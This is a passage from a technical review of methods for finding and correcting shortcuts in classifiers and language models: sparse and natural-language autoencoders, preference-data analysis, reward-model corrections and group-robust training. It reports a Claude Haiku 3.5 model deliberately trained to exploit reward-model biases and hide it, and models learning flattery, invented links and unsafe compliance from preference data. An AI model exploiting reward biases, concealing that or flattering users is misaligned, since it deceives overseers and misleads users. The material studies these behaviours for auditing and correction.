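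The reason was that, in the dataset, texts by ChatGPT were more likely to end with a full stop and texts by people were more likely to end with a space. The probes read the activations at the end of each text, so they could easily detect this difference. A detector that relied on it would fail on human texts once their trailing spaces were trimmed.

Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for the cue without an autoencoder. They ran a logistic regression trained on the same activations over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were again punctuation marks. Inspecting the standard classifier's top-scoring tokens therefore revealed the cue just as well as the autoencoder did. Counting the last characters of the texts would also have revealed it, without any model.

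The autoencoder was still somewhat convenient, because public websites already describe many sparse features and a developer may be able to look up a suspicious one in minutes. An autoencoder can also list cues separately, while a logistic regression produces a single direction that may combine several. If a detector used both final punctuation and some aspect of ChatGPT's style, the tokens that scored highest on the regression's direction might show only the stronger cue.

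A second dataset, of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, gave a similar result. A feature for ungrammatical text was often active on sentences labelled grammatical, and many of those sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. The logistic regression also picked out such sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than the logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels.

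### Cues that explain only part of a failure

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether deleting spurious features helps when the data change. They chose three tasks in which probes built on sparse features did badly on altered test data. For each task, they took the eight most informative features, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and then removed the least relevant features.

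One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the altered test used French translations. The most relevant feature responded to mentions of living rooms, and the least relevant to objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the best feature raised the AUC on French sentences by 0.024. The same approach raised the AUC by 0.052 on a second task, judging whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

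These gains were small compared with the losses they were meant to repair. The living-room feature alone had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. It was a sensible feature for the task, and no reader would have deleted it, but it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The probe failed because the feature was too narrow, which removing spurious cues cannot fix. A developer who finds a spurious cue in a failing model may wrongly assume that it explains the whole problem.

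Building a classifier from readable features might help it avoid shortcuts, but the evidence is mixed. Bricken and colleagues tested classifiers on prompts translated into other languages and encodings. Their feature-based classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues ran eight tests with altered data, and logistic regression on raw activations did better than the sparse features on most of them.

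Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Bricken and colleagues may come from the choice of dataset, since Bricken and colleagues studied only one subject, or from the baseline. Bricken and colleagues used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and did the same with the raw activations, a method that suits raw activations poorly. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave only the sparse features access to the whole text, the features did better than the standard probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When they added a better way of combining raw activations across the text, the share fell to 8.7%.

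## Faulty training data found by reading large language models

When a classifier relies on a shortcut, tests can count the wrong labels it gives, but a large language model writes free text, so a shortcut may appear only as odd behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic encountered such a case while training Claude Opus 4.6, when early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English.

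*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers converted a model's activations into readable text. The text led them to faulty training examples.

### Russian replies to English prompts

One English prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The text decoded from the activations for the original prompt also referred to Russian at words that came before "vodka".

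They then studied five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the decoded text mentioned each language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The decoded text suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of the reply's language.

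The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. The only clues to the reply's language in such a prompt are traces of the original, such as an unusual phrase or a local topic, so training would reward the model for using them to guess the user's native language. The researchers later found training examples like this. If these examples caused the language switching, it was a shortcut, because the traces predicted the reply's language in the faulty examples but don't predict which language a user writing in English wants.

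The evidence for that cause is good but incomplete. Replacing "vodka" ruled out one cue but did not identify the others. The researchers do not describe testing whether the replies returned to English after removing the "Russian" information from the activations, or after retraining the model without the faulty examples. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the data "caused" the switching, while the paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis.

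Neither account of the case gives the number of faulty examples or explains what Anthropic did with them. The accounts also don't give the rate of language switching before or after a repair, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to investigate why the model kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, when its own calculations gave 24. They already suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and the decoded text helped them trace the behaviour to its training data.

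### How activations become text

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

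‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R(V(h)) is the rebuilt activation. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

Training has three steps:

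1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would focus on at the end of each one.
2. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses when given the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
3. The verbalizer describes many new activations, and reinforcement learning favours the descriptions that let the reconstructor come closest to the original. The reconstructor keeps learning too. The finished autoencoders explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

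Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method doesn't require anyone to work out what each feature means. But the training doesn't reward true descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer often invents details, including quotations that aren't in the input. They therefore rely on general themes more than details, and on claims that recur at several nearby words, and the references to Russian meet both criteria.

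In other cases, they checked whether the decoded text describes something that affects the model's output. For example, the decoded text suggested that Opus 4.6 had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They do not report a similar test for the language switching.

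The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the third training step took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on every word of a long conversation is impractical.

### False descriptions that still work

Other researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's first guesses. They trained several autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one autoencoder, they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. Another copy of Claude then judged the descriptions of 1,000 new texts, counting a statement as plausible if it was true of the text.

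| Claude's first descriptions | Variance explained, before reinforcement learning | Variance explained, after | Plausible statements, before | Plausible statements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false descriptions rebuilt the activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder's statements less plausible. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is true.

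One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and the part of a description that covers the last word matters most for rebuilding the activation. An autoencoder trained only on that part explained 0.67 of the variance.

In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to all of Claude's descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor. This suggests that the repeated references to Russian in the Opus 4.6 case were not just left over from Claude's guesses, since training would probably have removed them if they were useless.

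The small model may also exaggerate the problem. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of statements about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about people or other named things and 24% of those about details. The researchers used the decoded text to work out what to look for in the Russian case, but with error rates like these, the matching training data is the strongest evidence.

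### Style and other cues in human preferences

Translated prompts are a fault in examples that show a model what to write. Developers also train chatbots on preference data, in which each example has a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person preferred. Often they first train a reward model, a language model that gives each response a score, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. If people tend to choose responses with neat headings, the chatbot can raise its score by adding headings without improving its answers.

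Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such cues in seven collections of preference data. Their method has three steps:

1. A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.
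2. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match.
3. For each remaining feature, they fit a logistic regression to people's choices:

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count and σ converts the sum to a probability. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer responses. If β is 0.5, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature raises a 50% chance of winning to 62%.

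The table shows some of the results. LMArena is a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and HH-RLHF is a collection that Anthropic published.

| Data | Property of the response | Change in predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 points |
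| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points |

The sustainability result is the clearest example of a possible shortcut. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain it. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model trained on this data might give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability even when the user asks about it, but they did not test this.

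The refusals on LMArena are a different kind of problem. In pairs where this feature was strong, one response typically refused a harmful request and the other often complied, and users mostly chose the second. The label records what users wanted, but a developer may not want a chatbot to learn that preference.

Movva and colleagues corrected this by swapping the labels of the pairs where the feature was strongest, then training a reward model with about 3 billion parameters. They tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where a reward model has to pick the best of several responses. Swapping 1,000 labels raised accuracy on the safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

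This is a large gain from a small edit, but the original score was very low. Other reward models of similar size, trained on different data, score above 80% on the same safety questions. A developer who cared about safety could do better by choosing another dataset, unless the LMArena data had some other advantage.

The method analyzes the training data rather than the trained model, since the numbers in step 1 come from a general-purpose text model. Researchers had already noticed that training on LMArena data made models less safe, and a project that used language models to search the data for patterns also found many unsafe choices. The sparse features were still useful because they gave each pair a score, which researchers could use to identify the labels to swap. They also revealed over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as an earlier method that prompted a language model and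 missed the unsafe preferences.

The same cue affects the rankings customers use to compare chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the LMArena rankings with the labels swapped, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company that repairs its reward model could therefore drop on a public leaderboard that still counts the original votes.

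### Predicting what a chatbot will learn

Movva and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the data, and their features describe the responses without the prompts. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps. They studied Dolci, a public collection used to train the open Olmo models, and took their sparse features from the activations of the model they were about to train, a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

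They grouped related features and measured how much more active each group was in preferred responses than in rejected ones. To find behaviour limited to one kind of prompt, they compared

Δ = (average difference for those prompts) − (average difference for all other prompts)

A positive Δ means the data favours the behaviour more strongly for those prompts than for other prompts. This comparison can show whether data that generally favours refusals encourages caution about weapons or excessive caution about everything.

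Then they trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones without using a reward model. One version of the analysis starts from the responses, and its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation across groups of features in how the model's output changed. The version that starts from the prompts accounted for 58%, partly because some groups of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. The researchers tested the model on prompts from Dolci itself, so the predictions may be less accurate for other users' prompts.

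The analysis found that the data taught the model several unwanted behaviors. One was complying with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests than before. The data also taught the model to format heavily, flatter users who proposed speculative physics theories, and add web links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

The researchers compared several corrections. One of the most successful, reward shaping, subtracts a score for the unwanted property from the reward:

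r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures the property and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a response with a table has a reward of 2.0 and a formatting score of 1.5, while a plain response has 1.8 and 0.2. With λ at 0.5, their corrected rewards are 1.25 and 1.7, so training favours the plain one. Another correction, token filtering, leaves out the parts of the training text that show the property, such as the symbols for bold type.

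These two worked best against heavy formatting, bringing it back towards the level before preference training, usually with little loss on general benchmarks. But trying to reduce one habit, such as bold type, often reduced tables and emojis too. Sparse features affected the other habits less than simpler detectors did, but they also removed less formatting overall.

Reward shaping was also the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests in tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Raising λ made the models refuse more often than the original data would have taught them to. Removing bad examples cannot do this, because it only stops the models from learning from those examples.

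The results were weaker for behaviour tied to particular prompts. The researchers tried to correct four such behaviours: invented links, flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction and recognising which benchmark a question came from. The best correction reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The questionable fan fiction still increased after they removed the matching examples from the preference data. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training, which shows that cleaning only the dataset under inspection can miss the main source of a problem.

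Bhalla and colleagues measured formatting by searching for the relevant symbols, and a developer could find that cue by counting them in preferred and rejected responses. The case for sparse features is stronger for flattery about physics, which few people would think to count. Even there, the researchers used the features to sort and compare the data, and a language model reading groups of similar examples might have found the same pattern. The paper does not compare the two methods.

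### Reward models built from readable features

A developer can also build the reward model itself from readable features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, kept the first half of a Llama 3 model, attached a sparse autoencoder and calculated the reward as a weighted sum:

r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i at the end of the response and wᵢ is its weight. Training on 80,000 pairs minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the reward of the preferred response and r₂ that of the rejected one. Anyone can then look up which features raised or lowered a score, much as doctors could read the terms of the pneumonia model.

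| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| Same design, features learned from single words | 4.3 billion | 71.5 |
| Same design, random starting values instead of features | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1, used as a judge | not public | 72.3 |

The readable model scored 1.8 points higher than an ordinary one with more parameters. This is evidence that a model can be readable without losing accuracy, at least at this size. Two versions built from a smaller Llama model scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

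Zhang and colleagues did not look for a shortcut, so the gain did not come from removing one. They did show that editing works, since increasing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of good responses to safety questions and left other scores almost unchanged.

Their examples also show how a cue could escape notice. GPT-4o named the features, and it labeled one with a positive weight "ethical considerations". But one of the three example texts for that feature only invites the user to ask more questions. If the feature often responds to polite closing lines, the reward model scores responses higher for politeness, and a developer who read only the labels would miss this.

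*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies such cues by planting them. The researchers took pairs of responses that a reward model had judged correctly and edited them until it chose the worse response. In one test, they added a warning to the better response and a sentence calling the other one helpful and safe. In another, GPT-4o rephrased both responses, focusing on the words that most affected the reward.

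Sparse features made the changed pairs much easier to detect. On rephrased pairs from Anthropic's data, a small classifier was 92% to 95% accurate using sparse features, compared with 51% to 56% using raw activations. The researchers then tried three corrections. Two suppress the parts of the activations that the changes had made unusually strong, one using raw activations and the other using sparse features. The third uses sparse features to adjust each reward, and is trained on changed pairs with known answers. The table shows how many wrong choices each correction reversed on Anthropic's data, for two of the four reward models tested.

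| Reward model and change | Raw activations suppressed | Sparse features suppressed | Learned adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, added sentences | 10.3% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Llama 8B, rephrasing | 8.0% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen 4B, added sentences | 40.8% | 60.5% | 95.2% |
| Qwen 4B, rephrasing | 28.6% | 44.0% | 33.3% |

The learned adjustment worked well on added sentences, which a simple text search could also find. On the rephrased pairs in the table, every method reversed fewer than half of the errors, while choosing at random would reverse half. The learned adjustment did better on rephrased pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true, where it reversed 52% to 82% of the errors, depending on the reward model. In the tests in the table, the learned adjustment had the side effect of changing RewardBench 2 scores by at most 0.6 points, while suppressing sparse features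 cut Qwen's score from 83.0 to below 60.

The experiment shows that sparse features are useful inputs for an automatic correction. It doesn't show that reading those features improves a reward model, because no step required a person to read one. It also doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers selected pairs on which their changes had succeeded.

### Searching the model or searching the data

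An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing reading activations with reading data. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The model's training data included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to trace the model's odd habits to this common cause.

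According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The autoencoder's training text did not include the invented documents, so the information came from the model.

The autoencoder gave no further advantage to agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse, because they expected the fault to lie in the later stages and looked mainly there, but the autoencoder did help them.

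The Russian replies resemble this last situation, since Anthropic had all the data but did not know where the fault was. Once someone suspected mismatched languages, a program that identifies languages could easily list every example with an English prompt and a non-English reply, and a person could then set aside requests for translation. The odd replies alone might have justified that search. Reading the activations made the suspicion more specific by suggesting that the model was responding to signs of the user's native language rather than choosing languages at random.

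A company that trains its own models can usually check such a suspicion in its data, but one that builds a product on someone else's model often can't, because few developers publish their training data. If the model's weights are public, its activations may be the only place the company can look for the cause.

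## Corrections with and without inspection, compared

Many of the gains in the earlier cases followed inspection but may not have depended on it. Once someone has named a cue and labelled the examples that contain it, a developer can often correct the model without looking inside. For example, balancing the data produced most of the improvement on Müller and Berens's chest radiographs. Researchers who propose inspection-based corrections usually compare them with Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, two methods that need only group labels.

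### Training on the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence. Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight q_g, multiplies it by exp(ηL_g) during training, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The step size η controls how fast the weights change. For example, if two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The next step then depends mostly on the group with the higher loss.

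Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data, because no group then has a high training loss for the weights to correct. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy at classifying celebrities' hair colour was 41.1% under both Group DRO and ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation by adding a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's parameters, and Group DRO reached 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty scored 37.8%, so the penalty did not help by itself.

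Small groups are also easier to memorise than large ones. To counter this, a further adjustment adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. On the images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds, where the smallest group had 56 training images, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training, but every training example needs a group label.

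### Refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting needs far fewer labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which introduced the method, showed that networks often learn the right features but give them too little weight. A network trained on the pasted birds scored 73.8% on its worst group, and 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94% in a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background in training.

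The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of features. Suppose there are two features, bird shape (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and background (+1 for water, −1 for land), with weights of 1 and 3. A landbird over water then scores −1 + 3 = 2, so the network classifies it as a waterbird. Reweighting discards these weights and fits new ones on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. In that set, the background is unrelated to the type of bird, so its weight falls towards zero and the classification depends on the bird's shape.

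The table gives worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks. In the benchmark of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are associated with contradictions. In the benchmark of online comments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the cue is the mention of a group such as Muslims.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted birds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
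| Celebrities' hair colour | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Online comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

These gains of 9 to 42 points came without anyone looking inside a network, and they are as large as most of the gains that followed inspection. As in earlier cases, average accuracy fell, here by 1 to 5 points when weighted by how common each group was in training.

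Reweighting can only use features that the network has learned. In one artificial test, each image had a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck, and the digit predicted the label perfectly. The network largely failed to learn the difference between cars and trucks, so refitting could not recover it. Useful information may also disappear before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reported significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks after refitting a classifier on features from every layer.

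In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried reweighting on the ISIC skin images with coloured patches. No real cancer in that collection has a patch, so they pasted patches onto half of the cancers in the test set and onto 60 cancers in the set used for refitting.

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy after reweighting |
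|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancer, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| All images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues present the rise from 64.4% to 85.8% as a large gain in worst-group accuracy, and their heatmaps show that the refitted network still gives some weight to patches. Surprisingly, though, the first column shows that the ordinary network detected as many cancers with a patch as without one, so the patch was not causing it to miss them. Rieger and colleagues' patch experiment lacked this test, and the result suggests that patches did less harm than the literature assumes.

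Much of the improvement probably came from the change in class balance. The training set had over seven benign images for every cancer, while the refitting set had equal numbers, which alone would push the network towards classifying lesions as cancer. This would also explain the extra false alarms on benign lesions without patches. Lowering the decision threshold might have achieved much the same. The 98.6% on cancers with patches may reflect a new shortcut, if pasted patches look different from real ones and the refitted network learned that a pasted patch means cancer.

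### Images that change the model's answer

Counterfactual knowledge distillation relies on inspection and needs no group labels. Sidney Bender and others proposed it in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed it further. A counterfactual here is a slightly altered copy of an image that makes the model change its answer. The method has five steps:

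1. Train an image generator on the same data as the classifier.
2. For each image, use the generator to make small, realistic changes until the classifier switches to the other class.
3. Show both versions to an expert, who decides whether the altered image really belongs to the other class.
4. If it doesn't, add it to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

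Suppose a classifier has to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in its training data are women. The generator alters a photograph of a blond woman until the classifier answers "not blond". If the new picture shows a woman with dark hair, the classifier has used the right feature, and the picture is discarded. If it shows a blond man, the classifier has used gender. Once the expert confirms this, the picture becomes a new training example from the rarest group.

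An expert inspecting a blond-hair classifier needs to know what blond hair looks like but doesn't have to suspect that the model uses gender. Inspection can also work when the training data has no examples from the rare groups, whereas group DRO and reweighting need examples from every group. Marks and colleagues repaired a classifier trained on such data, biographies of professors and nurses, by inspecting its features.

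Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by using feedback accuracy instead of ordinary validation accuracy. Feedback accuracy is the share of altered images that the expert accepts as belonging to the new class. If the expert accepts 30 of 100 before retraining and 90 of 100 afterwards, most alterations that change the retrained classifier's answer also change the image's class in the expert's judgment.

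Two experiments support this explanation of why the method works. On a simple task with coloured squares, feedback from a person and from a model trained on unbiased data both improved the classifier, while random verdicts reduced it to guessing, so the gain came from the judgements, not simply from having more images. The generator also mattered. On images of tissue from two hospitals, the preferred generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three others produced no gain.

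### Five corrections applied to the same networks

Delzer and Bender compared counterfactual distillation with four other corrections, starting from the same faulty networks each time. Two were Group DRO and reweighting. The other two use a concept direction for the cue. Projection, the version of ClArC that removes this direction from the activations, was followed here by some retraining. The other, which they call RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction.

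They used five image collections:

- **Squares:** the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- **Blond:** the cue is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the task is to tell early ovarian follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, and the cue is their size.

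Follicles has 1,507 images and a natural cue. The researchers cut each of the other datasets down to 1,000 images, in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98% of images, which leaves two rare groups with eight training images each. In the asymmetric version, the cue is evenly split in one class and nearly constant in the other, which leaves one rare group with eight training images.

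The table shows average group accuracy, with correct group labels for the four methods that need them. The means in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | Concept penalty | Projection | Group DRO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
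| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
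| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Counterfactual distillation gained 19 points on average, compared with 4 for reweighting and 7 for Group DRO. The two concept-direction methods gained 11 and 14 points. They are the closest test of whether access to a network's internals helps, because they used the same group labels as reweighting and Group DRO. But projection did no better than Group DRO on worst-group accuracy. Both averaged about 48%, up from 22% before correction, while the concept penalty averaged 61% and counterfactual distillation 63%.

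Counterfactual distillation's lead depends heavily on the cue. On Squares and Smiling, where the researchers planted the cue, it beat the better of the two label-only methods by 14 to 33 points. On Blond and symmetric Camelyon17, it led by 6 to 10 points. On Follicles, the only dataset left unaltered, it led reweighting by 1.2 points, a gap that one or two images in a small test group could close.

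The ranking reverses on asymmetric Camelyon17. Reweighting came first, with projection and Group DRO within a point of it. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%, while counterfactual distillation lowered it to 36.2% and gained nothing on average. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but only a pathologist could judge whether the changes made sense. A developer in a specialised field could face the same problem, with no clear way to fix it.

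### How fair the comparison was

Reweighting was at a disadvantage because it reused training images. Kirichenko and colleagues advise refitting on images that the network has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare. For eight of the nine versions, the refitting set had 32 images, and the network had usually memorised most or all of them. The loss on these images was already close to zero, so refitting changed little. On Follicles, the refitting set had 372 images, the network classified 81.6% of them correctly before refitting, and reweighting gained 10 points.

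Group DRO also started from a network that had memorised its rare examples, although Sagawa and colleagues designed it to train networks from scratch.

Counterfactual distillation, by contrast, used a model trained on balanced data as the expert, which a developer might not have. The method therefore drew indirectly on information from unbiased images, and anyone who has such images could train on them directly. A person could judge the altered images instead, but the study generated four for each original. For a set of 1,000 originals, judging all 4,000 at ten seconds each would take about 11 hours. If someone already knows the cue, labelling it in the 1,000 originals would be quicker.

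The comparison is not independent either, since Bender helped invent the winning method and both researchers worked on the 2025 paper about it. That paper reports identical results for Group DRO, projection and counterfactual distillation on the five datasets it shares with the new study, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence for those methods. The results for reweighting differ. Its score on symmetric Camelyon17 fell from 71.9% in the 2025 paper to 63.2% in the 2026 study, while its score on Follicles rose from 73.3% to 82.7%. These differences of about nine points show how unstable scores can be with so few images.

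The choice of settings also depended partly on luck, since eight of the nine versions had only two validation images from each rare group. This hurts methods with many settings most. Even on Follicles, which had more of these images, projection scored 76.6% with the settings that did best in validation, while another choice of settings would have scored 81.1%.

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, and got usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Even for those five, a person had to pick out clusters by eye after much trial and error, because automatic clustering almost never worked. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only six belonged there. On average across the five versions, Group DRO scored about one point lower than with correct labels, and the other three methods that need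 labels scored three to four points lower. Counterfactual distillation was unaffected because it doesn't need group labels, which is the strongest practical argument for using it.

All nine networks had the same small design and started from random parameters. The image networks in the benchmarks for Group DRO and reweighting were pretrained on ImageNet, and two of the four benchmarks had well over 1,000 training examples in their smallest group. Bender and colleagues tested one pretrained model, UNI, on Camelyon17. With only a new last layer added, it scored 70.6% before correction, 73.6% after reweighting and 75.2% after counterfactual distillation. A 1.6-point advantage over reweighting would rarely justify training an image generator and hiring an expert.

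Delzer and Bender also cite several larger benchmark studies with mixed results, some of which found that ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. Those studies didn't test counterfactual distillation or the concept penalty, so they don't directly contradict the new results, but they do suggest that a method's lead in one set of experiments often doesn't carry over to the next. The case for inspection-based correction is strongest when rare examples are very scarce and nobody has labelled the cue. A developer who has hundreds of labelled rare examples and a pretrained network should try reweighting first, since it takes minutes and has few settings to tune.

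### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Group labels are useless until someone has thought of the cue, so inspection would be most valuable if it could reveal a cue nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues, whose experiments with planted tags showed that heatmaps can highlight a cue the model ignores, also tested whether heatmaps can reveal an unsuspected one. They imagined an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks at heatmaps of images that don't contain it.

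They compared such heatmaps from a model that relied on the tag with those from a normal model. On hand radiographs, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods, so the two models' maps differed. But an engineer usually has only one model and can't make this comparison. On radiographs with the tag, the maps were more alike, at 0.51 to 0.55, which makes it harder to tell a faulty model from a sound one when the cue is visible.

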